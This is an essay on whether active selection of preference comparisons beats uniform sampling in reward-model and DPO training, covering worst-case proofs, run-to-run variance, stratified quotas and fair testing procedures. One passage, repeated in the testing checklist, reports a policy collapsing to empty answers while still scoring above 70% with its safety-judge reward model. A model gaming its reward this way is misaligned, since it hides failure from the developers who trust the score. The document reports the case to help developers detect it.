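### The pool is already relevant

Oh and colleagues suggest that random pairs did well because the current policy had just generated all the candidates. Every pair shows responses the policy might produce, so a label on any pair is likely to be useful.

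In robotics, Hu and colleagues improved PEBBLE considerably by drawing random queries from only its latest recordings. Ibarz and colleagues got more from improving the agent's behaviour than from scoring queries. They first trained their agents to imitate human players, which led the agents into parts of the games that random exploration rarely reaches and gave raters more varied clips to compare. The demonstrations typically halved the human time needed for the same performance. In Q\*bert, an agent with demonstrations and 1,100 labels played better than one with 6,800 labels and no demonstrations. The demonstrations also trained the policy directly, so the better clips don't explain all of the improvement.

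This explanation is untested for chatbots. Oh and colleagues generated candidates from the current policy in every experiment, so they had no stale or irrelevant pool to compare with. A relevant pool can also contain many useless pairs, such as the near-copies among the sixteen answers that Asghari and colleagues collected for one prompt. Active selection from candidates like these helped Asghari and colleagues use far fewer labels.

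Selection may help more when a pool mixes many sources, which would help explain why selecting for a quality gap worked so well in Melikidze and colleagues' 30-model pool.

### A strong pretrained model needs little correction

For their other explanation, Oh and colleagues draw on the LIMA hypothesis that a language model acquires nearly all its knowledge during pretraining and needs only a modest number of good examples to learn how to present it. If preference training mostly adjusts style, almost any broad sample of comparisons will do. For example, a chatbot can learn to be less wordy as easily from a question about gardening as from one about tax.

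They saw the same pattern with GPT-5-nano, GPT-5-mini and GPT-5 as judges, and concluded that better labels would not have made active selection work. But all their policies had been extensively pretrained, so they couldn't check whether selection matters more for a weaker model. They also left open what happens above 70 billion parameters.

One of their own results is hard to reconcile with this explanation. If nearly any sample will do, uniform and active selection should produce similar policies. But on the harmlessness task with GPT-5-mini as judge, Qwen3 1.7B had a win rate of 85% with uniform selection and 66% with active selection, with a standard deviation of about one point for each method. The choice of comparisons evidently mattered a great deal, and active selection produced a worse set. The explanation better fits the instruction-following results with the three GPT-5 judges,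 where even the best policy won only 58% of the time. Training had little effect there, so better selection had little to improve on.

### One odd prompt in a thousand

All these comparisons use averages, and uniform sampling looks much worse if the worst case matters. The example of one odd prompt among 1,000 comes from a proof by Das and colleagues, which uses N prompts, two answers per prompt and two features. With N = 1,000, the numbers are:

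| | 999 ordinary prompts | The odd prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Feature difference, better answer minus worse | (1, 0) | (−0.5, 0.87) |
| True reward gap | 6.9 | 6.9 |
| Predicted gap after ten uniform labels | 13.8 | −6.9 |

The true weights on the two features are 6.9 and 12. For an ordinary prompt, the better answer has one more unit of the first feature. For the odd prompt, it has half a unit less of the first feature but 0.87 more of the second. The score gap between the two answers is 6.9 in both cases, and in general it is the natural logarithm of N − 1. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a rater picks the better answer with probability 1 − 1/N, which here is 99.9%.

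Now suppose a developer draws ten prompts uniformly and sends each pair to a rater. Uniform sampling fails if two things happen:

1. All ten draws miss the odd prompt. The probability is 0.999¹⁰, or 99%.
2. The raters pick the better answer all ten times. This probability is also 0.999¹⁰.

Together they have a probability of 0.999²⁰, or just over 98%. In that case, all ten labels favour the first feature and none test the second. The proof limits the overall size of the weights to its true value, 13.8, and the best fit puts all of that on the first feature. The reward model then predicts that the better answer to the odd prompt is worse by 6.9, so the policy picks the wrong one.

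Adding labels helps only slowly. With 100 labels, the same calculation still gives a failure probability of about 82%, and uniform sampling needs nearly 700 labels for an even chance of including the odd prompt. The very clear preferences simplify the proof, but the problem doesn't depend on them. With noisier raters, a method that leaves untested weights at zero would normally make the same mistake, because the first feature alone points to the wrong answer.

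All of this is consistent with the good average results. The policy loses 6.9 points of reward on one prompt and nothing on the other 999, so its average loss is about 0.007. Its accuracy over the whole pool is 99.9%, and a test on 100 random prompts would probably show no errors. Zhao and Jun criticise the worst-case measure for focusing on a single prompt, and for most chatbots an average is probably the better guide. But if a mistake on that one prompt does 1,000 times as much harm as a mistake on any other, the prompt matters slightly more than the other 999 combined.

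APO, the method that Das and colleagues propose, finds the odd prompt almost at once. At the start, the predicted gaps for all 1,000 prompts are equally uncertain. If the first query is an ordinary prompt, its label reduces the uncertainty about the first feature. The odd prompt then has the most uncertain gap, so APO queries it next. The practical version updates its uncertainties only between batches, so it might not query the odd prompt until the second batch.

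The odd prompt stands out because its features differ from those of the prompts already labeled, regardless of which answer the rater chose, so a passive design can detect it just as well. The theorem therefore shows that uniform sampling can fail badly, but not that avoiding this failure requires active selection.

It also doesn't show how often real pools contain such prompts. The experiments by Das and colleagues can't show this either, because they report average accuracy, rewards and win rates, which one failure in a thousand would not noticeably change.

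### When active choice has a better chance

**Rare cases matter a lot.** If a developer can name these cases in advance, a quota is simpler than an active method. Setting aside 50 of 500 labels for questions about drug doses guarantees coverage and needs no uncertainty estimates. Active selection or a statistical design is more useful for cases that nobody thought to list, but only if the features capture what makes those cases different. If a reward model represents a question about a child's dose in the same way as one about an adult's, any score computed from that representation will be the same for both.

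Uniform sampling wastes labels when the pool is full of near-copies. If 90% of the candidates are variations on one comparison, about 450 of 500 uniformly sampled labels will go to those variations, leaving about 50 for everything else. Removing the near-copies requires no labels and may solve much of the problem before any active method is used.

**Labels come from expensive experts.** Suppose an active method needs a third fewer labels but adds 14 cents of computing to each one it requests. It saves money once a label costs more than about 29 cents. Most human labels cost more than that when raters have to read long answers, and a specialist's cost far more. But Oh and colleagues found no consistent reduction in the number of labels needed, and without one the extra computing isn't justified at any label price.

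**The uncertainty estimates are good.** A developer can check this on a few hundred labels from a random first batch. After training on half of them, the model should make more mistakes on the queries in the other half that it is more uncertain about. The developer should also be able to distinguish queries the model is uncertain about from those on which raters simply disagree, which requires asking several raters the same question. Reward models with a small number of fixed features, like those in Zhao and Jun's experiments, are the most promising candidates. Those experiments don't show how much a more accurate reward model improves the language model trained on it, so a developer who wants a better chatbot still has to test the language model itself.

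## Why results differ from run to run, and how to test a strategy fairly

Even a test on the finished language model can mislead if the developer trains only a few models with each selection method. Suppose five runs with one method have win rates between 59% and 61%, and five runs with another have win rates of 70%, 70%, 70%, 70% and 20%. Both methods average 60%. A developer who can train several models and keep the best would prefer the second method, but a developer who can train only one would have a one-in-five chance of getting the model with a 20% win rate.

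Averages over a few runs can also differ when the method is the same. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters* (2017), researchers trained a simulated running robot ten times, changing only the random seed (the number that sets the computer's random choices). They split the runs into two groups of five, and the difference between the groups was significant on a standard test (p = 0.0016). Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer (2018), in *How Many Random Seeds?*, got p = 0.031 from two groups of five runs with another algorithm. If one group had used active selection, it would have looked like a success or a failure even if the selection method had no effect.

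### Where the variation comes from

The draw of queries is the easiest source to calculate. Suppose 2% of the pool is about drug doses. A uniform batch of 50 contains one such query on average, but the chance that it contains none is

0.98⁵⁰ = 0.36

A randomly drawn first batch contains exactly one comparison on drug doses in 37% of runs, two in 19% and three or more in 8%. If the pool stays the same, the chance of still having no label on drug doses falls below 0.01% after ten batches. Active selection also depends partly on luck, because its first batch is usually drawn at random and used to train the model that chooses the second.

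Label noise also makes results differ from run to run. If raters pick the better answer 75% of the time, a single label is wrong in a quarter of runs, and the majority of three labels is wrong in 16%. Many experiments don't capture this variation because they reuse recorded labels. Melikidze and colleagues, for example, kept the judge's scores fixed when they measured how stable their pipeline was.

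A model's starting weights and the order of its training data also vary. Melikidze and colleagues measured several sources separately, with five runs for each. These are the standard deviations of the average benchmark gains:

| What changed between runs | Policy | Reward model |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (same seed each time) | 0.004 | 0.004 |
| Training seed | 0.003 | 0.011 |
| Pairs chosen by double reverse Thompson sampling | 0.006 | 0.025 |
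| Pairs chosen by DeltaUCB | 0.006 | 0.011 |

Runs with the same seed still differ because graphics processors don't always add numbers in the same order, which changes the rounding. Changing the seed added no further visible variation for policies. Reward models were more sensitive to the seed, especially on the benchmark's questions about ties, where the standard deviation was 0.072 with different seeds and 0.008 with the same one.

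Double reverse Thompson sampling picks pairs by random draws, and its reward models varied the most. Variances add, so if randomness in training contributed as much here as it did with fixed data, it would account for only about a fifth of the total variance (0.011² / 0.025²), and the choice of pairs would account for the rest. DeltaUCB makes no random draws, and its reward models varied no more than those trained on fixed data. However, five runs give only a rough estimate of a standard deviation.

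Each batch of labels changes the policy that generates the next pool, so a small early difference between runs can grow into a large one. Suppose raters like clarifying questions, and 2% of the pairs in the first pool include one. In one run, the first batch contains such a pair, the policy learns to ask more questions, and the share in the next pool rises to 6%. In another run, the first batch contains none, the other labels push the policy towards guessing, and the share falls to 0.5%. The chance that the next batch of 50 contains no clarifying questions is then 5% in the first run and 78% in the second. Later batches can't be relied on to correct the second run, because its policy now rarely produces the questions that raters would have preferred.

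Oh and colleagues recorded an extreme case of a policy damaging its own supply of data. They trained Gemma 2B with labels from Beaver, a reward model for safety. The policy's answers averaged 206 characters at the start, 97 after 100 training steps and 59 after 200. Ten of 16 sampled answers were empty by step 200, and all 16 were empty after step 500. Because the policy wrote the candidates for every round, there were fewer and fewer non-empty answers to compare. Its win rate, as measured by Beaver, was still above 70%.

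### Fixed quotas for each part of the pool

Stratified sampling removes much of the luck in drawing queries. It divides the pool into groups, called strata, and takes a fixed number of queries from each:

1. Before collecting any labels, turn the queries into embeddings and cluster them.
2. Give each cluster a quota. With proportional quotas, a cluster that makes up 2% of the pool gets one query in every batch of 50.
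3. Draw the queries uniformly within each cluster.
4. If a cluster gets more than its share, reduce the weight of its labels when fitting the reward model. For example, if the 2% cluster gets five of the 50 queries, each of its labels should count 0.2 times and every other label about 1.09 times.

If the drug-dose queries form their own cluster, the chance of missing them falls from 36% to zero. The method is passive and needs no uncertainty estimates. (A developer who cares more about drug doses than their share of the pool suggests can skip the reweighting.)

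Quotas also make results steadier even when no group is rare. Suppose raters prefer the shorter answer 90% of the time in one half of the pool and 10% of the time in the other, so the overall figure is 50%. With 50 uniform labels, the estimate of that figure has a standard deviation of 7.1 percentage points, partly because some batches contain more queries from one half. With 25 labels from each half, the standard deviation is 4.2 points. Uniform sampling would need about 139 labels to be that precise.

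*Optimal Stratified Allocation for Rare-Event Onset Forecasting in Dependent Sequences* (2026) proves a similar result for estimates of a forecasting model's average loss. Uniform sampling draws as many rare cases on average as proportional quotas do, but the number varies by chance, which makes the estimate less precise.

The benefit depends on whether the clusters separate the cases that matter. If the clusters reflect topic, and 2% of the queries in every topic involve a potentially offensive joke, a batch of 50 will still miss all of them 36% of the time.

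Quotas can also reflect how varied each group is. Neyman allocation makes each quota proportional to the group's size times its standard deviation. Given 50 labels and two equally large groups, one where raters split 50 to 50 and one where they split 95 to 5, it would assign about 35 labels to the first and 15 to the second. *Towards Efficient Disaster Response via Cost-effective Unbiased Class Rate Estimation* (2024) points out that this resembles uncertainty sampling, since it also favours cases near 50%, but it keeps some labels for the rest. Neyman allocation works well for estimating an average. Its weakness for training a reward model is that a 50–50 split may be pure label noise.

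Quotas don't help choose among the queries within a group. *On the Importance of Adaptive Data Collection for Extremely Imbalanced Pairwise Tasks* (2020) tested this on tasks such as finding duplicate questions, where almost all pairs are negative. The stratified samples used every positive example, which no developer could do in practice, yet they scored more than ten points lower in average precision than uncertainty sampling. Uncertainty sampling must have found more informative negatives.

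### Collapsed runs in online DPO

The clearest evidence that selection can affect stability comes from Oh and colleagues' comparison of uniform and active selection. In seven of the 27 combinations they tested, the change in accuracy on general benchmarks had a standard deviation of more than ten points for at least one of the methods. All figures are in percentage points, from three runs:

| Task | Policy | Judge | Uniform | Active |
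|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness | Gemma 2B | Beaver | −9.55 ± 15.90 | +0.06 ± 0.36 |
| Harmlessness | Gemma 2B | DeBERTa | −12.35 ± 14.08 | −0.39 ± 0.84 |
| Harmlessness | Llama 3.2 3B | DeBERTa | −11.54 ± 16.03 | −0.88 ± 0.95 |
| Instruction following | Llama 3.2 3B | DeBERTa | +1.11 ± 0.57 | −9.42 ± 18.90 |
| Instruction following | Llama 3.2 3B | Skywork | −10.44 ± 17.88 | −0.68 ± 0.72 |
| Instruction following | Qwen3 1.7B | Skywork | −9.44 ± 15.78 | −9.50 ± 14.57 |
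| Instruction following | Gemma 2B | Skywork | −9.63 ± 17.11 | −9.40 ± 16.83 |

One collapsed run among three would produce a spread larger than the average loss. For instance, changes of −0.4, −0.4 and −27.9 have a mean of −9.6 and a standard deviation of 15.9, which almost exactly match the first figure in the table. Someone training Gemma this way would be more likely to lose almost nothing or nearly thirty points than about ten.

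The second row fits this pattern less neatly. Its mean is −12.35 and its standard deviation is 14.08, so the two better runs must have lost at least four points on average, and more than one run probably did poorly.

Oh and colleagues conclude that active selection may reduce variance in fragile settings but doesn't bring meaningful gains in win rate. In the first two rows, active selection did have higher average win rates than uniform sampling, 76% against 55% with Beaver and 97% against 79% with DeBERTa. The DeBERTa gap probably reflects one failed uniform run. Two uniform runs at about 98% and one at 42% would give the reported mean and spread, and the two good runs would match active selection. With Beaver, both methods had a standard deviation of about 20 points, so three runs are too few to tell which was better.

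The evidence that active selection is more stable is also weak. On harmlessness, only uniform sampling had these large spreads, but on instruction following both methods did. Over all 27 combinations, uniform sampling had six large spreads and active selection had three. If the two methods were equally prone to them, nine would split at least this unevenly about half the time. Oh and colleagues are more cautious in their abstract, where they report that active selection did not reduce variance significantly better than random sampling.

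They also write that the stabilising effect shrank with stronger models. This is true with Beaver as judge, where uniform sampling changed accuracy by only +0.02 points for Qwen3 and −1.25 for Llama. But with DeBERTa as judge, Llama did about as badly as Gemma. The choice of judge seems to matter at least as much as the strength of the model, since neither method collapsed with any judge from the GPT-5 family. This may be partly because the listed learning rate for those judges was a fifth of the rate for the others.

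Results from another kind of training also suggest that larger models vary less from run to run. *Correctness vs Efficiency* (2026) used reinforcement learning to train language models to write code, and ran each method three times. The standard deviation in accuracy was about half a point or less for models with 32 billion parameters, and 0.7 to 1 point for models with 7 billion.

### What repeated tests of active learning have found

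Researchers in ordinary active learning, where people label single items such as images, have studied this problem for longer. *Towards Robust and Reproducible Active Learning Using Neural Networks* (2020) found that published results for random selection varied a lot between studies. One active method also scored about 55% in one paper and 47% in another, on the same image data with the same share of labels. In the researchers' own comparison, random selection did better than earlier papers had reported, and the leading active methods beat it only slightly and under narrow conditions.

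Werner, Burchert and colleagues (2024), in *A Cross-Domain Benchmark for Active Learning*, tested how the number of runs affects results. They ran margin sampling, their best method overall, 100 times on one data set, then repeatedly drew three or five of those runs at random, treating each draw as a published experiment. Margin sampling beat random selection over all 100 runs, but it did worse than random selection in some of the small draws and far better in others. Draws of 50 runs all came close to the true average. When they reran their whole comparison with three runs per method, the ranking of the methods also changed. Most of the earlier benchmarks they list used between two and five runs.

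Werner and colleagues also estimated how much room for improvement there was. At each step, they tried a small sample of candidates with their true labels and kept the one that most improved test accuracy. This beat every real method by at least 5%. Gleave and Irving had suggested a similar check for preference data, which would be worth doing before blaming a selection method for failing.

Results from a single run are even less reliable. *Training-Free Human-in-the-Loop Anomaly Detection via Memory Bank Correction* (2026) compared active and passive querying for spotting defective products over 20 runs. On pictures of toothbrushes, the change in performance from a single run ranged from −0.03 to +0.31 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the kind of querying that did better could differ from run to run.

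### How many runs are enough

The number of runs each method needs is roughly

16 × σ² / d²

where σ is the standard deviation between runs and d is the smallest difference worth detecting. The 16 comes from 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)². The 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of size d. If win rates vary by 2 points between runs and a difference of 1 point matters, each method needs 16 × 4 / 1 = 64 runs. A difference of 4 points would need only four.

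Turned around, the formula shows that n runs per method can reliably detect a difference of about 4σ/√n:

| Experiment | Runs per method | Detectable difference, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| Oh and colleagues | 3 | 2.3 |
| Christiano and colleagues (robot tasks) | 5 | 1.8 |
| Melo and colleagues | 5 | 1.8 |
| Muldrew and colleagues | 9 | 1.3 |
| Lee and colleagues (B-Pref) | 10 | 1.3 |
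| Zhao and Jun | 50 | 0.6 |

A few runs can be enough when results vary little between runs. Policies in Melikidze and colleagues' pipeline had a standard deviation of 0.006, so six runs per method would be enough to detect a difference of 0.01. For reward models trained on pairs from double reverse Thompson sampling, detecting a difference of 0.02 would take about 25 runs.

The formula underestimates how many runs a small experiment needs because it treats σ as known. Colas and colleagues show that an estimate of σ from five pilot runs is about 6% too low on average and can easily be 40% too low. In one of their examples, an error of that size cuts the calculated number of runs from 17 to 7. They recommend at least 20 pilot runs, followed by more runs than the formula gives. Most developers can't afford to train a large language model 20 times to plan an experiment, but they could first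 estimate σ on a smaller model.

Pairing can reduce the number of runs considerably. In each pair, both methods start with the same seed, test split and first batch, and the developer analyses the difference between their scores. The number of pairs needed is about

8 × (standard deviation of the differences)² / d²

If the two scores in a pair are uncorrelated, this again gives 64 in the first example. With a correlation of 0.75, it gives 16. *Faithful Activation Verbalization* (2026) used paired seeds to compare models before and after DPO. The average gain on one measure was 0.089 and the differences had a standard deviation of only 0.010, so five pairs were plenty. Pairing may help less when comparing two selection methods in online training, because the policies diverge once their batches differ.

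These formulas also assume that results roughly follow a bell curve, which isn't true when some runs collapse. If a method collapses in one run out of ten, there is a 73% chance that none of three runs will collapse. It takes 29 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one collapse.

### A fair test

The following procedure avoids the most common ways of mistaking luck for a better selection method.

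1. **Measure the noise.** Repeat the uniform baseline with new seeds and nothing else changed. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), researchers who did this with their own training recipe found that variation between training runs was about twice as large as the error bar people usually quote. Use the result to set the number of runs, and decide what difference would matter before seeing any comparison.

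2. **Give both methods the same pool, label budget and tuning effort.** Melikidze and colleagues list 12 combinations of settings for their active methods. If all 12 were equally good and each had one run, the best would still score about 1.6 standard deviations above the true average. For their policies, that is a gain of about 0.01 from luck alone. The chosen setting therefore needs fresh runs with new seeds.

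3. **Use separate random seeds for separate jobs.** With a single seed, one extra random draw by the selection method changes every later draw, including the model's starting weights. *Towards Comparable Active Learning* (2023) uses one seed for selection, one for splitting and ordering the data, and one for the model. The seeds can then match within each pair of runs and vary between pairs.

4. **Compare several label budgets.** Suppose active selection reaches accuracies of 58%, 62%, 64% and 65% after 100, 200, 300 and 400 labels, and uniform sampling reaches 56%, 60%, 64% and 66%. Either method can win, depending on when the experiment stops. The average over all four budgets favours active selection, 62.3% to 61.5%, but a developer with 400 labels should still choose uniform sampling.

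5. **Use more than one yardstick.** A sensible set would be a judge that didn't supply the training labels, general benchmarks, and accuracy on rare but important cases. Someone should also read a sample of the answers, since a policy that wrote only empty ones had a win rate above 70%. Small benchmarks need repeated evaluation. In *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025), scores of the same models had standard deviations of 5 to 15 points when only the evaluation seed changed, partly because one of the tests had just 30 questions. Repeating the evaluation doesn't replace repeating the training, though.

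6. **Show every run.** Lee and colleagues report the interquartile mean, which leaves out the lowest and highest quarters of the results and averages the rest. For runs at 20, 60, 61, 62, 62, 63, 63 and 64, it is 62, while the ordinary mean is 57. The interquartile mean describes a typical run better, but it hides the collapse completely, so the worst run belongs next to it.

7. **Give the size of the difference and its uncertainty.** For small numbers of runs, Colas and colleagues prefer Welch's t-test, which allows the two methods to have different spreads, to the bootstrap, which resamples the observed results. In their data, the bootstrap's false-alarm rate was about 10% with few runs, twice the intended rate. The runs are also what count as observations. A thousand test prompts answered by one trained policy are still only one run.

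8. **Count all the costs.** These include the computing for selection, the candidate answers that no rater ever sees, and any labels used for tuning. *Active Learning for Biodiversity Monitoring* (2026), a review of another field that relies on expert labels, found that studies almost never count the cost of labelling validation data.

Every such test should include a uniform-sampling baseline, but some don't. *The Speed-up Factor* (2026) reviewed 306 papers that tested active-learning methods, and 241 of them used random sampling as a baseline.

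A claim that uniform sampling is just as good needs evidence too. If active selection leads by 0.5 points with a 95% confidence interval from −3 to +4, the difference is not statistically significant, but active selection could still be usefully better. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026) recommends choosing a margin in advance and claiming equivalence only if the whole interval lies inside it. With a margin of 1 point, an interval from −0.8 to +0.9 would qualify. Many reported ties between active and uniform selection rest on three to five runs, so they show only that any advantage was too small or too irregular to detect.

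### Cheap ways to make runs steadier

Apart from quotas, the simplest protection is to mix uniform queries into active batches. *Improving annotator selection in Active Learning* (2025) recommends adding random queries to uncertainty sampling as an easy way to get some diversity. Suppose 2% of the queries in the pool are about drug doses, and an active method never selects them because the reward model is wrongly confident about them. If ten of the 50 queries in each batch are uniform draws, the chance of having no label on drug doses after ten batches is 13%. With 25 uniform draws per batch, it is 0.6%.

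The uniform queries also let the developer correct the active method's bias by reweighting. If ten of 50 queries are drawn uniformly, no label needs more than five times the normal weight. The uniform labels are also a fair sample for checking the reward model, as long as the developer tests it on them before using them for training. The best mix for preference learning is unknown, and each uniform query replaces one that the active method ranked higher.

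A larger first batch is less likely to miss a small group of candidates. The chance of missing a group that makes up 2% of the pool falls from 36% with 50 queries to 13% with 100 and 2% with 200. A larger first batch should help most when the policy generates its own candidates, because a group missed early can then stay missing. But doubling the first batch brought no big gain in most of the B-Pref tasks, and it leaves fewer labels for later rounds.

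These measures may not prevent a collapse caused by a weak judge, but saving the policy regularly and checking the length of its answers takes little effort and can reveal one early. In the Gemma run that ended in empty answers, the average length had halved after 100 of the 625 training steps. A developer who noticed this could have stopped, gone back to an earlier version and changed the judge or the learning rate before paying for the remaining labels.
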